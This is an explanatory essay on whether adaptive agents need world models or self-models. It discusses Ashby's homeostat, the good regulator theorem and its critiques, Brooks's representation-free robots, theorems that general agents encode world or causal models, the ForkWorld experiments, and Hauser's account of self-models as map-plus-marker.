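The cruise control can handle a weak engine but not a reversed connection to the throttle. With the connection reversed, each correction would slow the car further, and the error would grow from 8 to 12, 18 and 27 km/h. In the 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could recover from this kind of fault. He described it in his book *Design for a Brain*.

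The homeostat had four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet. Each magnet's position controlled an electric current, and the currents moved the magnets. Ashby wanted every magnet to stay near the centre of its range. With some wirings, a magnet he pushed aside swung back, as in ordinary feedback, but with others the magnets ran to the ends of their ranges. When a magnet went beyond its limits, a switch in that unit moved to another of its 25 positions, which changed the strength and direction of the unit's connections. Ashby had taken the values from a table of random numbers. If the magnet was still out of range a few seconds later, the switch moved again. The four switches allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, and the machine kept the first one that brought all the magnets back within their limits.

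Ashby reversed some of the homeostat's connections by hand and, separately, tied two of its magnets together so that they had to move as one. In each case the switches kept stepping until they reached a wiring that was stable under the new conditions. He had not worked out a wiring for tied magnets, so the situation was novel to the machine in the sense used here. The homeostat responded to a change in its own wiring as it did to an outside disturbance, because its switches stepped only when a magnet went out of range.

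This is a clear case of a system coping with changes to itself without a self-model. The switch positions are part of the wiring rather than a representation of it, just as the actual length of a robot's leg is part of its body.

But the search is blind and can take a very long time. Suppose a larger machine has 20 variables, each with an even chance of being stable under a random setting, and all must be stable at once. The machine would have to try about a million settings on average (2²⁰). If each variable could settle separately and keep its setting, each would need only two tries on average. Ashby therefore argued that large adaptive systems must consist of parts that can adapt more or less independently. The homeostat also kept no record of earlier solutions, so if an old fault came back, it had to search again.

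### How many responses a regulator needs

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby described the law of requisite variety, a limit that applies to every regulator. "Variety" means the number of different possibilities. Suppose a heater has three settings, which add 0, 10 or 20 degrees to the outside temperature. The table gives the resulting room temperature in degrees Celsius, with the best setting for each kind of weather in bold.

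| Outside temperature | Heater off | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | **20** |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | **25** |
| 10 | 10 | **20** | 30 |
| 15 | 15 | **25** | 35 |
| 20 | **20** | 30 | 40 |
| 25 | **25** | 35 | 45 |

No choice of settings can keep the room at one temperature in all six kinds of weather. Each temperature appears at most once in each column, so three settings can produce it in at most three kinds of weather. With six disturbances and three responses, there are therefore at least 6 ÷ 3 = 2 outcomes.

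The law assumes that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. This assumption fails for a deep cellar, which stays at 12 degrees all year without a regulator. Where the assumption holds, a self-model can't overcome the limit, because a heater with three settings would still have only three if it had a perfect model of itself.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby later claimed, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), that a regulator needs a representation of the system it regulates as well as enough responses. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* presents this claim as a stronger version of requisite variety. Conant and Ashby wrote that their theorem changed model-making "from optional to compulsory", and inferred that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming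 models of its environment.

The theorem concerns a system with states *S*, a regulator with actions *R*, and outcomes *Z* that depend on both. Conant and Ashby define successful regulation as making the entropy of *Z*, a measure of how unpredictable the outcomes are, as low as possible. Their proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that in some state the best regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B.
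2. It could take the action that leads to the more common outcome slightly more often. If A and B were the only outcomes, with overall probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, a shift to 70 and 30 would cut the entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits.
3. The regulator was therefore not the best. In any one state, all the actions that the best regulator takes must lead to the same outcome.
4. Choosing among those actions at random gains nothing, so a simpler regulator can always take the same one. Its action is then a function of the state of the system.

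Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because of this function. The bold entries in the heater table define such a function, since each outside temperature has a single best setting. A lookup table with six entries would therefore count as a model of the weather. Conant and Ashby concede that other regulators may be just as successful without being models, though they call these "unnecessarily complex". So even by their own definition, they did not prove that every good regulator is a model.

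The function can also be constant. Thobani imagines a golfer on a green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole. The simplest good regulator holds the putter at one arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees, wherever the hole is. A constant angle is still a function of the hole's position, so it counts as a model of that position even though it contains no information about it.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, suspects that the original Good Regulator paper has the most misleading title and summary he has ever seen on a mathematical paper. He notes that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, so a regulator that merely copied its input would pass as a model. Even if the regulator has to infer the state from other data, the argument shows only that it behaves as if it worked out the state first, not that it does so internally.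 A commenter on Wentworth's post quotes the mathematician John Baez, who got stuck on the paper because Conant and Ashby "don't clearly state the hypotheses and conclusion of their theorem". The same commenter objects that low entropy is not the same as success, since a regulator that did nothing and left the streets reliably full of rubbish would score well. Another replies that "good" meant only good at keeping things regular.

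Wentworth's repaired theorem adds a memory that can hold only limited information. For example, a robot might inspect a building and have to decide what to remember before it receives an errand. If the errand is always to leave by the nearest exit, the robot only needs to store a direction. But the possible errands might be so varied that any difference in what it learned about the building would change the best action on at least one of them. In that case, the smallest memory that still allows the best choice every time must hold exactly what the robot learned about the building. This gives the second premise some support, but only for a system that performs as well as possible across many tasks with a minimal memory. Even then, the robot may need to model only the building and not itself.

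*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently general agents encode a world model, using a stricter definition of the term. The model must estimate, within a bounded error, how likely each next state is after each action, so a fixed putter angle would not qualify.

### Beliefs attributed by an observer

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a result that covers every good regulator by changing what it means to have a model. They describe an agent by its internal states, the action it takes in each state, and a rule for how sensor readings change its state. The environment has its own states and responds to each action with a new state and a sensor reading. Both are deterministic and change in discrete time steps.

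An observer then chooses a *good set*, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. Some of these combinations may lead to failure later. A *regulating set* is a non-empty part of the good set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists.

For example, suppose a heater warms a room by one degree per step when on, and the room cools by one degree per step when the heater is off. A thermostat turns the heater off when the room reaches 22 degrees, turns it on at 19, and otherwise leaves it alone. The good set contains every combination of temperature and heater state in which the room is between 19 and 22 degrees. Two of these combinations lead out of the set in one step, because a room at 22 with the heater on will warm to 23, and a room at 19 with the heater off will cool to 18. The other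 six form a regulating set, in which the heater is either on with the room at 19, 20 or 21, or off with the room at 20, 21 or 22.

Virgo and colleagues turn this set into beliefs. An observer can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19, 20 or 21 degrees when the heater is on, and at 20, 21 or 22 when the heater is off. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's might. If the heater is on and the sensor reads 22, the thermostat switches to "off", and the corresponding belief includes 22. The person would know that the room was at exactly 22, but the definition allows for forgetting, so a belief may be less precise than the evidence. The theorem shows that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met.

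The beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its only "belief", which never changes, is that the door and its surroundings are somewhere in the regulating set. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, change with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues place many systems between these extremes. They reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers must start by building a model, since the beliefs may just be an observer's description of a device that already works.

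The theorem also applies to an agent that regulates itself, such as an animal that keeps its body temperature steady. The good set then restricts only the agent's states, but the beliefs are still about the environment, because the theorem defines them by listing the environment states that may accompany each agent state. There is no corresponding list of possible agent states. Virgo and colleagues therefore conclude that a good regulator of itself must have a model of its environment, which they find "perhaps surprising".

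That conclusion depends on where the observer draws the boundary between the agent and its environment. If the agent is a whole walking robot, including its legs, the beliefs are about the ground, but if it is only the robot's control program, the legs are part of the environment and some of the beliefs may be about them. The same machine could therefore seem to have a model of its body under one boundary and not the other. The theorem can't show that flexible systems need self-models in the sense used here, because that sense requires a state inside the system that can be wrong and be corrected.

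### Intelligence without representation

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case for doing without models in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). As Richens and colleagues summarise it, he proposed that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action without explicit representations. He built robots from layers of simple behaviours that ran at the same time. In one robot, the lowest layer steered away from obstacles the sonar detected, another made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The robot had no map that could go out of date. If someone moved a chair, the next sonar reading showed where the chair was now.

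This matters in unforeseen situations because that is when a stored model is most likely to be wrong. After a six-legged robot loses a leg, a simulation of its original body is misleading, but its tilt sensor is as accurate as before.

Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, had developed a similar view at the same MIT laboratory. He argued that continually redeciding what to do allows a better response to opportunities and accidents than executing a plan. David Chapman wrote the program Pengi to help Agre implement his ideas. Pengi played a video game by representing things through their relation to the player and the player's current activity, instead of giving each object a fixed identity. A robot could similarly represent an obstacle as "half a metre ahead" without storing its own coordinates. The description is relative to the robot, but no part of it represents the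 robot or could misstate the robot's location.

Agre did not reject representation altogether, and he assumed that the world is "fundamentally benign" and life almost wholly routine. His argument is therefore less convincing where a single unfamiliar event can be fatal. Brooks's position is also compatible with models that nobody designed. Richens and colleagues think that the success of learned agents without explicit models largely supports him, but they also cite growing evidence that such agents form implicit world models.

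### Errors that come too late

Feedback corrects only errors that the system can sense. A cruise control will hold a car at 100 km/h while the engine overheats, because its error signal does not include engine temperature. The homeostat could recover from tied magnets only because Ashby had already decided which quantities mattered and connected them to the switches. Designers or evolution can select these quantities without foreseeing what will disturb them, but a new danger may leave all of them unchanged until it is too late to respond.

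The system must also survive the error long enough to correct it. A cow's brain produces more heat when its blood cools, but the blood has to cool first. Conant and Ashby, who give this example, call regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because it can never remove all variation in the outcome. Usually, though, nerves in the cow's skin detect cold air and its body responds before the blood temperature falls. In an experiment they describe, icy air blown past the animal made its blood temperature rise without any initial drop.

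The cow doesn't need a model of itself for this, since evolution could have supplied a direct connection between cold skin and heat production. But then cold air is not a novel situation for cows. A walking robot at its first staircase may get no error signal until it is already falling, and feedback can't prevent the fall if nobody gave the robot a sensor and a rule for sudden drops. The robot would need some way to connect its next step with a fall it has never experienced, such as by predicting the step's result.

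## Whether general competence requires a model of the world

A system can avoid a first fall on a staircase by predicting the result of a step. According to the second premise, any system that copes with unforeseen situations must work out its responses from a model in this way. The good regulator theorem doesn't establish this, because even a constant action can count as a "model" under its definition. Richens and colleagues set out to prove a similar claim with a stricter definition of a model and a precise definition of general competence.

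### The theorem

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to each possible next state *s′* with a certain probability, *P*. For example, a robot that tries to step from the hall into the kitchen might get there with probability 0.7 and otherwise slip and stay in the hall. The agent always sees which state it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. Anyone who knows all the transition probabilities can simulate the environment, so good enough estimates of them count as a world model.

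A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and an agent may have a choice of sequences. A cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, which is three for the cleaning robot.

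The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it with probability 0.72 or more. The agent must meet this standard for every goal up to depth *n*, but it can work in any way at all. The theorem then shows how to calculate an estimate *P̂* of each transition probability from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

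|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the step into the kitchen, with *P* = 0.7, *n* = 100 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would have the same bound if it met that much lower standard up to a depth of 892. So even an agent that usually fails must contain accurate information if its goals are long enough.

The bound is much looser for rare events. With the same depth and failure rate, it is about 0.015 for a transition with a probability of 0.01, which is larger than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues accept that a competent agent need not have learned about such transitions. This is a problem for using the theorem to explain how systems cope with the unforeseen, since a rare accident is a typical unforeseen situation.

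### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

Suppose an observer wants to find out how often the robot's step reaches the kitchen. The observer gives the robot a goal that requires it to attempt the step ten times, returning to the hall after each attempt. With its first action, before any attempt, the robot must commit either to at most *k* of the ten attempts reaching the kitchen or to more than *k* doing so. The observer repeats the test with different values of *k* and records only the first action each time.

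| *k* | Chance of at most *k* | Chance of more than *k* | Choice of a perfect agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

A perfect agent switches at *k* = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7. (One version of the calculation first subtracts 0.5 from *k*, which gives 0.65.) Any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch, so ten attempts only narrow the probability to a range, and more attempts make that range smaller. Ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21, with one sub-goal for the first action and two for each attempt.

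An imperfect agent may choose the worse option when the two are close. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, but it would still have to choose "more than 5" and "at most 8", because the other options are too unlikely to succeed.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes such choices as bets, which makes the theorem easier to understand but less surprising. An agent that reliably makes the better bet about how often a step succeeds must have information about that step's success rate. The theorem therefore supports the second premise only if general competence includes competence at goals like these. A delivery robot might do its job for years without having to choose between "at most six" and "more than six". Nayebi also points out that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test.

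The goals don't have to be so contrived, though. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that a choice between two simple sequences is enough. Suppose a step succeeds 30 per cent of the time. A perfect agent would rather commit to three failures in a row (probability 0.34) than to one success (0.30), but would prefer one success to four failures in a row (0.24). Only success probabilities between about 0.28 and 0.32 fit both choices. Richens and colleagues give a more natural example, in which a maintenance robot can either repair a machine itself or find an engineer. To choose well, it needs to know which is more likely to work.

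In all these cases the agent must choose before it has tried anything. If the robot could attempt the step a few times first, it could start with no information and count its successes. The six-legged robot that recovered from a lost leg needed about eight trials, so it did not have to get its first choice right. Richens and colleagues note that an agent that can't feasibly learn a model beforehand will need to do some of its learning as it acts. The theorem thus leaves trial and error as an alternative for systems that can tolerate a few failures.

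### Testing the method on trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained agents on records of random actions between 500 and 10,000 steps long, using ten agents for each length. They then gave the agents choices between simple sequences like those above.

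Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about the result. The method still worked well. The average error fell from 0.171 with the least-trained agents and goals that allowed up to 10 attempts to 0.031 with the most-trained agents and much longer goals. For the least-trained agents, longer goals reduced the average error only to 0.155. Presumably the method was recovering these agents' own estimates, which were poor because they had seen so little of the environment.

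Nayebi later proved a version of the theorem that requires only a low average failure rate. An agent loses little by choosing the wrong option when the options' chances of success are 0.51 and 0.49, but a lot when they are 0.85 and 0.15. An agent with a low average failure rate therefore cannot often be wrong when the chances are far apart, and its choices in those cases are enough to estimate the probability. This helps to explain how the method could succeed with agents that sometimes failed completely.

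The experiment is weaker evidence that competent agents must contain models, because every agent tested built an explicit model from its training records and planned with it. The recovery method had access only to the agents' choices, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one.

### Goals that end after one step

Richens and colleagues also prove that agents with only immediate goals need no world model. Such an agent has to reach one of a set of states straight after its first action, so it only needs to know which action is most likely to get it there, not how likely that is. An agent choosing between two door handles should pick the first whether they work 90 and 20 per cent of the time or 30 and 10 per cent.

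The proof uses an environment where every action has the same effect. Every choice is then equally good, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any transition probability, and an observer can't place even a loose limit on the probabilities. In an ordinary environment, an observer could infer from the choices that one action was at least as good as another, but not how good either was.

The main theorem doesn't apply to a cruise control either, since a cruise control has one permanent goal. An agent needs a model when it must perform well on many different goals that take several steps. A system could cope with a wide range of disturbances without being general in this way, as feedback regulators do.

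### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Cifuentes extends it to agents that choose partly at random, but only if their failure rate is below one half. An agent that tossed a fair coin between "at most *k*" and "more than *k*" would succeed half the time whatever *k* was. Its failure rate would therefore be at most 0.5, but its choices would reveal nothing about the environment. Below that limit, randomness makes the estimates less accurate but still useful. For example, with a probability of 0.7, a failure rate of 0.1 and 50 attempts (a depth of 101), the error bound rises from about 0.07 to 0.11.

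Cifuentes also drops the assumption that the agent can see which state it is in. The result still holds, even if every state looks the same, because the agent has unlimited time. If it moves at random, it will eventually make the required number of attempts, so its only real decision is the first one, about which outcome is more likely. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has.

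Cifuentes suggests two changes that could make the result false. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that always observed the same thing could perform perfectly without knowing any transition probabilities. A penalty for taking longer might also undermine the proof, because moving at random would no longer be the best strategy. Both conditions apply to real robots, which can judge their progress only by what they sense and whose batteries run down.

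Nayebi's approach to hidden states fits such robots better, because its tests concern what the agent will observe. Suppose two rooms look identical, but a step succeeds with probability 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other. If the agent is equally likely to be in either, its next step will succeed with probability 0.7. An observer can infer only this average from the agent's choice about that step, and so can't always recover the hidden probabilities. But if the agent's earlier movements show which room it is in, and the right choices in the two rooms clearly differ, its memory must distinguish the two cases. Under these conditions, the theorem shows that the agent needs a certain kind of memory, not a full model of the environment.

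### New goals and new environments

The agents described so far face new goals in an environment that stays the same. A robot that loses a leg or walks onto ice must pursue the same goal under new conditions. Richens and Everitt (2024) had already proved a theorem about such changes in conditions in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

Suppose an agent looks at a barometer before deciding whether to carry an umbrella. In ordinary conditions, it only needs to know how often low readings and rain occur together. If someone jams the needle at "low", the agent should ignore the reading, because it no longer depends on the weather and has no effect on it. If the climate becomes wetter instead, the reading is still useful. To choose well in both cases, the agent has to know which variable influences the other.

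Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that makes nearly the best decision after each of a large set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model, meaning a model of which variables influence which and the probabilities involved. The model becomes exact as the agent's decisions become perfect. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to make good decisions after these changes. The post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains intuitively that the agent has to know how the immediate causes of success work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on.

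The proof again relies on finding the point at which the agent's choice switches. In a simple case, an observer tells the agent that someone will make it rain with probability *q* and will otherwise leave the weather alone. If carrying an umbrella on a dry day is as bad as going without one in the rain, the agent should carry it once the total chance of rain passes one half. If the natural chance of rain is 0.2, this happens at *q* = 0.375, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. An observer who sees the agent switch at 0.375 can therefore calculate that the natural chance of rain is 0.2. The observer can learn how other variables influence one another by asking similar questions about them.

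Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Transition probabilities give the chance of each combination of the next barometer reading and the next day's weather. An agent can use them to plan for any goal while the environment stays the same, but almost any set of them is compatible both with the reading influencing the weather and with the weather influencing the reading. The agent could therefore perform perfectly on every goal in its own environment and still make the wrong decision when the barometer's needle jams.

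The 2024 theorem applies only to agents that know which change has occurred, whereas a robot in trouble usually has to find out. It also assumes that the agents' decisions don't affect the environment, as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. This excludes a robot that changes its own position by walking. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 extension by Ceriscioli and Mohan to decisions that do affect the environment, and studies agents that are not told about the change.

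### Finding out what has changed

Yamin and colleagues consider an agent that may be in one of several environments without knowing which. They first prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state for the same goal, an agent that performs nearly as well as possible in both must usually have different memories when it reaches that state. Otherwise it would take the same action in both environments and be wrong in one. They also prove that if the agent's memory also contains enough information to predict how well each action would do on a suitable set of test goals, someone could use that memory to reconstruct approximately what each action does in the agent's current state.

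They tested both ideas in a small simulated maze called ForkWorld. A corridor splits into an upper and a lower arm, with a goal at the end of each. In one domain the commands "up" and "down" work normally, and in the other they are swapped. The agent is given the goal it should reach, but it can't tell whether the commands are swapped until it has tried one.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Network with no memory | 0.19 |
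| Network that sees a short window of recent positions and commands | 0.88 |
| Recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from step to step | 0.75–0.78 |
| Network with no memory that is told whether the commands are swapped | 1.00 |

Always choosing the same command would have succeeded half the time. The network without memory did worse because its training pushed it toward opposite choices at the fork, so it often remained there until time ran out. The recurrent networks may have scored lower because they were harder to train on this task, not because they had trouble working out the swap. A recurrent network that received this information directly still scored only 0.78.

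Yamin and colleagues then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the domain from each network's internal activity at the fork. On the agent's first visit, the classifier did no better than chance. After the agent had tried an arm and returned, accuracy rose to between 97 and 100 per cent for the networks with memory but stayed at chance for the network without it.

Support for the second theorem was less consistent. A separate network predicted the next position from one recurrent network's memory with an error rate of 17 per cent at the fork, compared with 46 per cent for always guessing the most common result. Predictions from the internal activity of the network with the window of recent steps had an error rate of 33 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for guessing. Yet that network reached its goal more often than any other that had to infer the swap, so among these networks,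 better performance didn't mean that internal activity allowed better predictions.

A memory can also meet the first theorem's requirement without containing anything like a prediction. Suppose a designer gave the agent a switch that reversed its "up" and "down" commands whenever the agent moved the wrong way. After one mistake, the switch would be in a different position in each domain. The homeostat worked similarly, changing its own wiring until its magnets were stable. The theorem shows that some internal state must differ between the domains, but that state need not describe them.

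### A table would pass the same test

Richens and colleagues recover the transition probabilities from the agent's policy alone. If an agent that plans with an explicit model were copied into a lookup table, the table would have the same policy, so an observer could recover the same probabilities from it. Like Block's conversation machine, the table would reproduce the original's behavior without the same internal processing. Richens and colleagues say they have shown that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

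If a world model is any internal information that is enough to predict the results of actions, the table contains one. But the second premise also claims that the system generates its responses from the model. The table's responses are already given, and an observer can work out the probabilities from them. To find out whether a system uses such information, researchers would have to look inside the system, alter the information and see what happens.

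A table that passed the test could even be small. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With ten values of *k* for each, the agent needs to store 20,000 choices between two options, which would fit in 2,500 bytes. To carry out its choices, it also needs a route to each state from every other, which adds about 400 entries. An observer could then recover an approximate world model from this table.

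That table would handle only the goals used in the test. A table for all possible goals would be unmanageable even in this tiny environment. There are 100 combinations of state and action, and a single-step goal can specify any set of them, which gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets. Longer sequences multiply the number further. An agent that could handle all of them in practice would have to compute its responses from something more compact, and the theorem shows that this must still contain the information in a world model.

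This does support a practical version of the second premise, but it concerns what information a general agent must hold, not how the agent holds it. The information could be in an explicit model or spread across a trained network. Brooks, who argued against explicit models, could accept that the connections between a robot's sensors and motors contain this information.

### Whether the model is about the agent

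Each transition probability describes the effect of one of the agent's own actions, but it combines the agent's abilities with the conditions around it, so a world model built from these probabilities doesn't necessarily include the agent. If the robot's step into the kitchen fails 30 per cent of the time, the probability of success is 0.7 whether the cause is a worn foot or a wet floor. Like the cruise control's running total, that figure doesn't stand for any particular feature of the machine.

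Comparing places might show whether failed steps are due to the foot or the floor. If steps fail equally often on every kind of floor, the foot is the likely cause. As long as nothing changes, a general agent doesn't need to make this comparison, because it can plan using only the combined failure rate. It therefore doesn't need a representation of its body. In the original theorem, it also doesn't need to keep track of its position, because it always sees the current state.

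The difference between the foot and the floor matters once one of them changes, and the original theorem doesn't cover such a change. If the state description leaves out the condition of the robot's body, losing a leg changes the transition probabilities, which the theorem assumes are fixed. If the description includes the body's condition, the probabilities can stay fixed, but a robot that loses a leg can't return to its earlier states unless someone repairs it. The theorem assumes that the robot can reach any state from any other.

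Suppose that damage reduces the chance of a successful step from 0.7 to 0.4, and the robot's policy stays the same. Given a choice between "at most 5" and "more than 5" successes in ten attempts, it will still choose "more than 5". That option's probability of success has fallen from 0.85 to 0.17, whereas the other would succeed with probability 0.83. The robot's failure rate on this goal has risen from 0 to about 0.8. An observer who tested the robot with such choices just after the damage would recover the figures for its old body.

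A self-model must be correctable, but the original theorem does not require the agent to correct its information, because an accurate estimate stays accurate in an environment that never changes. Richens and Everitt consider changes, but they exclude changes to the agent's decision itself. This seems to leave out a fault that makes the robot do something it did not choose.

ForkWorld comes closest to a change in the agent's body, because swapping an agent's commands has the same effect as crossing its wires. After one attempt, the successful networks held information about how their commands worked, used it to choose the next command, and could replace it in a later episode. This nearly meets the definition of a self-model. But turning the maze upside down would give an agent the same experience, and the networks could not distinguish the two changes and did not need to.

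The networks had also practised with both versions of the commands during training, so after the swap they only had to work out which of two known conditions they were in. A robot whose leg has snapped a third of the way along may be in a condition it has never encountered. Yamin and colleagues' theorems don't show how it could perform well there or what it would have to represent to do so.

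## Why the model might have to include the system

The third premise is that a general agent needs some information about itself, and the theorems about world models don't settle whether this is true. Hauser, a philosopher at the University of Barcelona, argues that some kinds of behaviour require such information. His argument is mainly about a system's position rather than its body.

### A map with a marker

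Hauser describes a man called Arsenius, who comes across a construction site on his way to work. The next morning he sees exactly the same things as he leaves the house, but he takes a different route. What he sees can't explain the change, so something he has stored must explain it. Hauser writes this as

O = f(I, x₁, x₂, …),

where O is the output (the behaviour), I is the sensory input, and each x is a further value that affects the response. For Arsenius, x₁ might be 1 if the usual road is blocked and 0 if it is clear. Behaviour is flexible, in Hauser's sense, when it depends on at least one such value as well as the input.

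Many simple devices pass this test, including a cruise control that keeps a running total of its errors. Hauser doesn't claim that this kind of flexibility needs a self-model. He distinguishes four grades:

1. The response depends on a stored value as well as the input.
2. The response depends on more of these values.
3. The response depends on a massive number of them.
4. The values capture objective relations between objects or events, such as the distance from a nest to a stream.

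He claims that a self-model is helpful when there are very many values, and necessary when the values capture objective relations.

Hauser uses "self-model" to mean an objective model of the world, like a map, together with a marker for the system's own state, like the blue dot in a navigation app. When the system moves, the marker moves and the map stays the same. He thinks systems can represent more than their location in this way. For example, a robot could have a scale from empty to full with a pointer at its battery's current charge.

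He contrasts this with dead reckoning, in which a system records the distance and direction of things from its current position. Such a system has no separate marker, because each entry already combines the thing's location with the system's own. Hauser gives the ant as an example.

His definition of a self-model is narrower than the one used here, which counts even a corrected figure for the length of one leg. If he is right, some flexible systems must represent their own position, but they may still have no information about their bodies.

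### What the marker saves

Suppose an animal remembers 1,000 landmarks by how far east and north of it they are. When it takes one pace north, every landmark is one pace further south of it, so it must update 1,000 entries. After 500 paces, it has made 500,000 updates. If it had a map with a marker for its own position, it would have moved only the marker, 500 times.

The map lets the animal postpone some of the calculation. To walk to a landmark, the animal has to subtract the marker's position from the landmark's. If the marker is at (120, 80) and a pond is at (150, 120), the pond is 30 paces east and 40 north, or 50 paces away in a straight line. An animal that heads for one landmark at a time therefore needs one update and one subtraction per pace instead of 1,000 updates. It would save nothing if it needed the direction of every landmark at every pace, and little if the landmarks were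 other animals that kept moving, because it would have to keep changing the map. So Hauser limits this advantage to cases where the system itself causes many of the changes.

A thousand subtractions take a modern processor about a millionth of a second, and a brain might be able to shift many entries at once. Saving computation is therefore a weak reason on its own to have a marker, unless there are far more entries or the hardware is very slow.

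A marker also makes mistakes easier to correct, which may matter more in unforeseen situations. Suppose a gust of wind carries an insect two metres east without its noticing. If it has a map, only the marker is wrong. Once the insect recognises one landmark, it can move the marker and again have the right direction to all the others. If it has a list, all 1,000 entries are wrong, and recognising one landmark corrects only one of them. To correct the rest, the insect would have to work out that they are all wrong by the same amount because it has moved.

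The animal could maintain its list of landmarks with less computation by leaving the old entries alone and adding a note that it has since moved three paces north. But this note would record the animal's own position relative to where it made the list. A system that tracks many unseen landmarks with little computation is therefore likely to keep a separate record of its own movement. It could avoid this by remembering only one or two places, or by looking again whenever it needed to know where something was, as Brooks's robots did.

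The record of past positions may be useful too. Hauser (2019) suggests in *Self-models and inferring who I am* that a system could discover its own lasting traits from patterns in the path of its marker, as a person might realise that they are often late. A walking robot that kept having to move its marker back could similarly infer from this record that its strides had become shorter.

### Relations without a marker

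Hauser's claim that a self-model is necessary is much stronger than his claim about resources. He argues that a system without a self-model represents everything as a difference from its own current state, and so can't represent how two other things relate to each other.

The problem with this argument is that an animal can calculate an objective relation between two places without a map or a marker for itself. Suppose an animal's home is at (3, 4), meaning three paces east and four north of the animal, and some food is at (6, 8). The animal can subtract one from the other to find that the food is at (6 − 3, 8 − 4) = (3, 4) from home. If the animal moves one pace east and two north, the coordinates change to (2, 2) for home and (5, 6) for the food, but the difference is still (3, 4).

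The animal can also act on the relation between the food and its home. If it carries food home only when the food is within six paces of home, and otherwise eats it on the spot, it will carry this food home, because the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5 paces. Its behaviour depends on how two objects are related, wherever the animal is, which is what Hauser's most sophisticated grade of flexibility requires.

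He could reply that the animal only calculates the relation and doesn't represent it. But the animal could store the result as "home to food: (3, 4)", and that entry would stay correct as the animal moved. With 999 such entries, one from home to each of the other landmarks, it would have a complete map without a marker.

If the animal then used this map to find its way, it would need to know where it was on the map. It could work this out from its own entry for home. If home is at (3, 4) from the animal, the animal is at (−3, −4) from home, so the entry would serve as a marker. But the animal doesn't need the map to reach any of these places, because its list already gives their directions. The example therefore refutes the claim that objective relations logically require a self-model, though a marker still has practical advantages.

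### The self as the origin

A defender of the necessity claim could say that the animal with the list tacitly represents itself, because "Home is at (3, 4)" is incomplete until we add "from me", and the animal is always at the origin, (0, 0).

Hauser (2025), in *Explicit self-representation and immunity to error through misidentification*, uses bats to show how such tacit information can become explicit. A bat's sonar gives it the distances of objects from itself. To transfer this information to a mental map of its surroundings, the bat has to place itself on the map, which makes explicit what was tacit in the sonar information. The bat can't be wrong about whose position this is, because it puts only information from its own senses into the sonar representation and uses that representation only to guide its own movements.

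If you feel hungry, you can't be mistaken about whose hunger it is. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. The thought "my coat is torn" lacks this immunity when you base it on a reflection in a shop window, because the reflection may be someone else's.

Because of the same immunity, the tacit self at (0, 0) is not a self-model in the sense used here. A self-model can be wrong and be corrected, as the entry for home can, but the origin stays at (0, 0) whatever happens. If we dropped the requirement that a self-model can be wrong and be corrected, a cruise control would also count as representing itself, because the speed it reads is its own. The third premise would then be true of almost any machine with a sensor, but we would learn nothing from it about coping with unforeseen situations.

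The assumption behind the origin can fail, though. Suppose someone accidentally connects a robot to another robot's camera. It will steer around obstacles in front of the other robot and crash into those in front of itself. A robot that only listed obstacles relative to itself would have no record of whose surroundings these were, and so nothing to correct. Explicitly representing whose surroundings the camera shows could help, if the robot could compare the images with its own movements.

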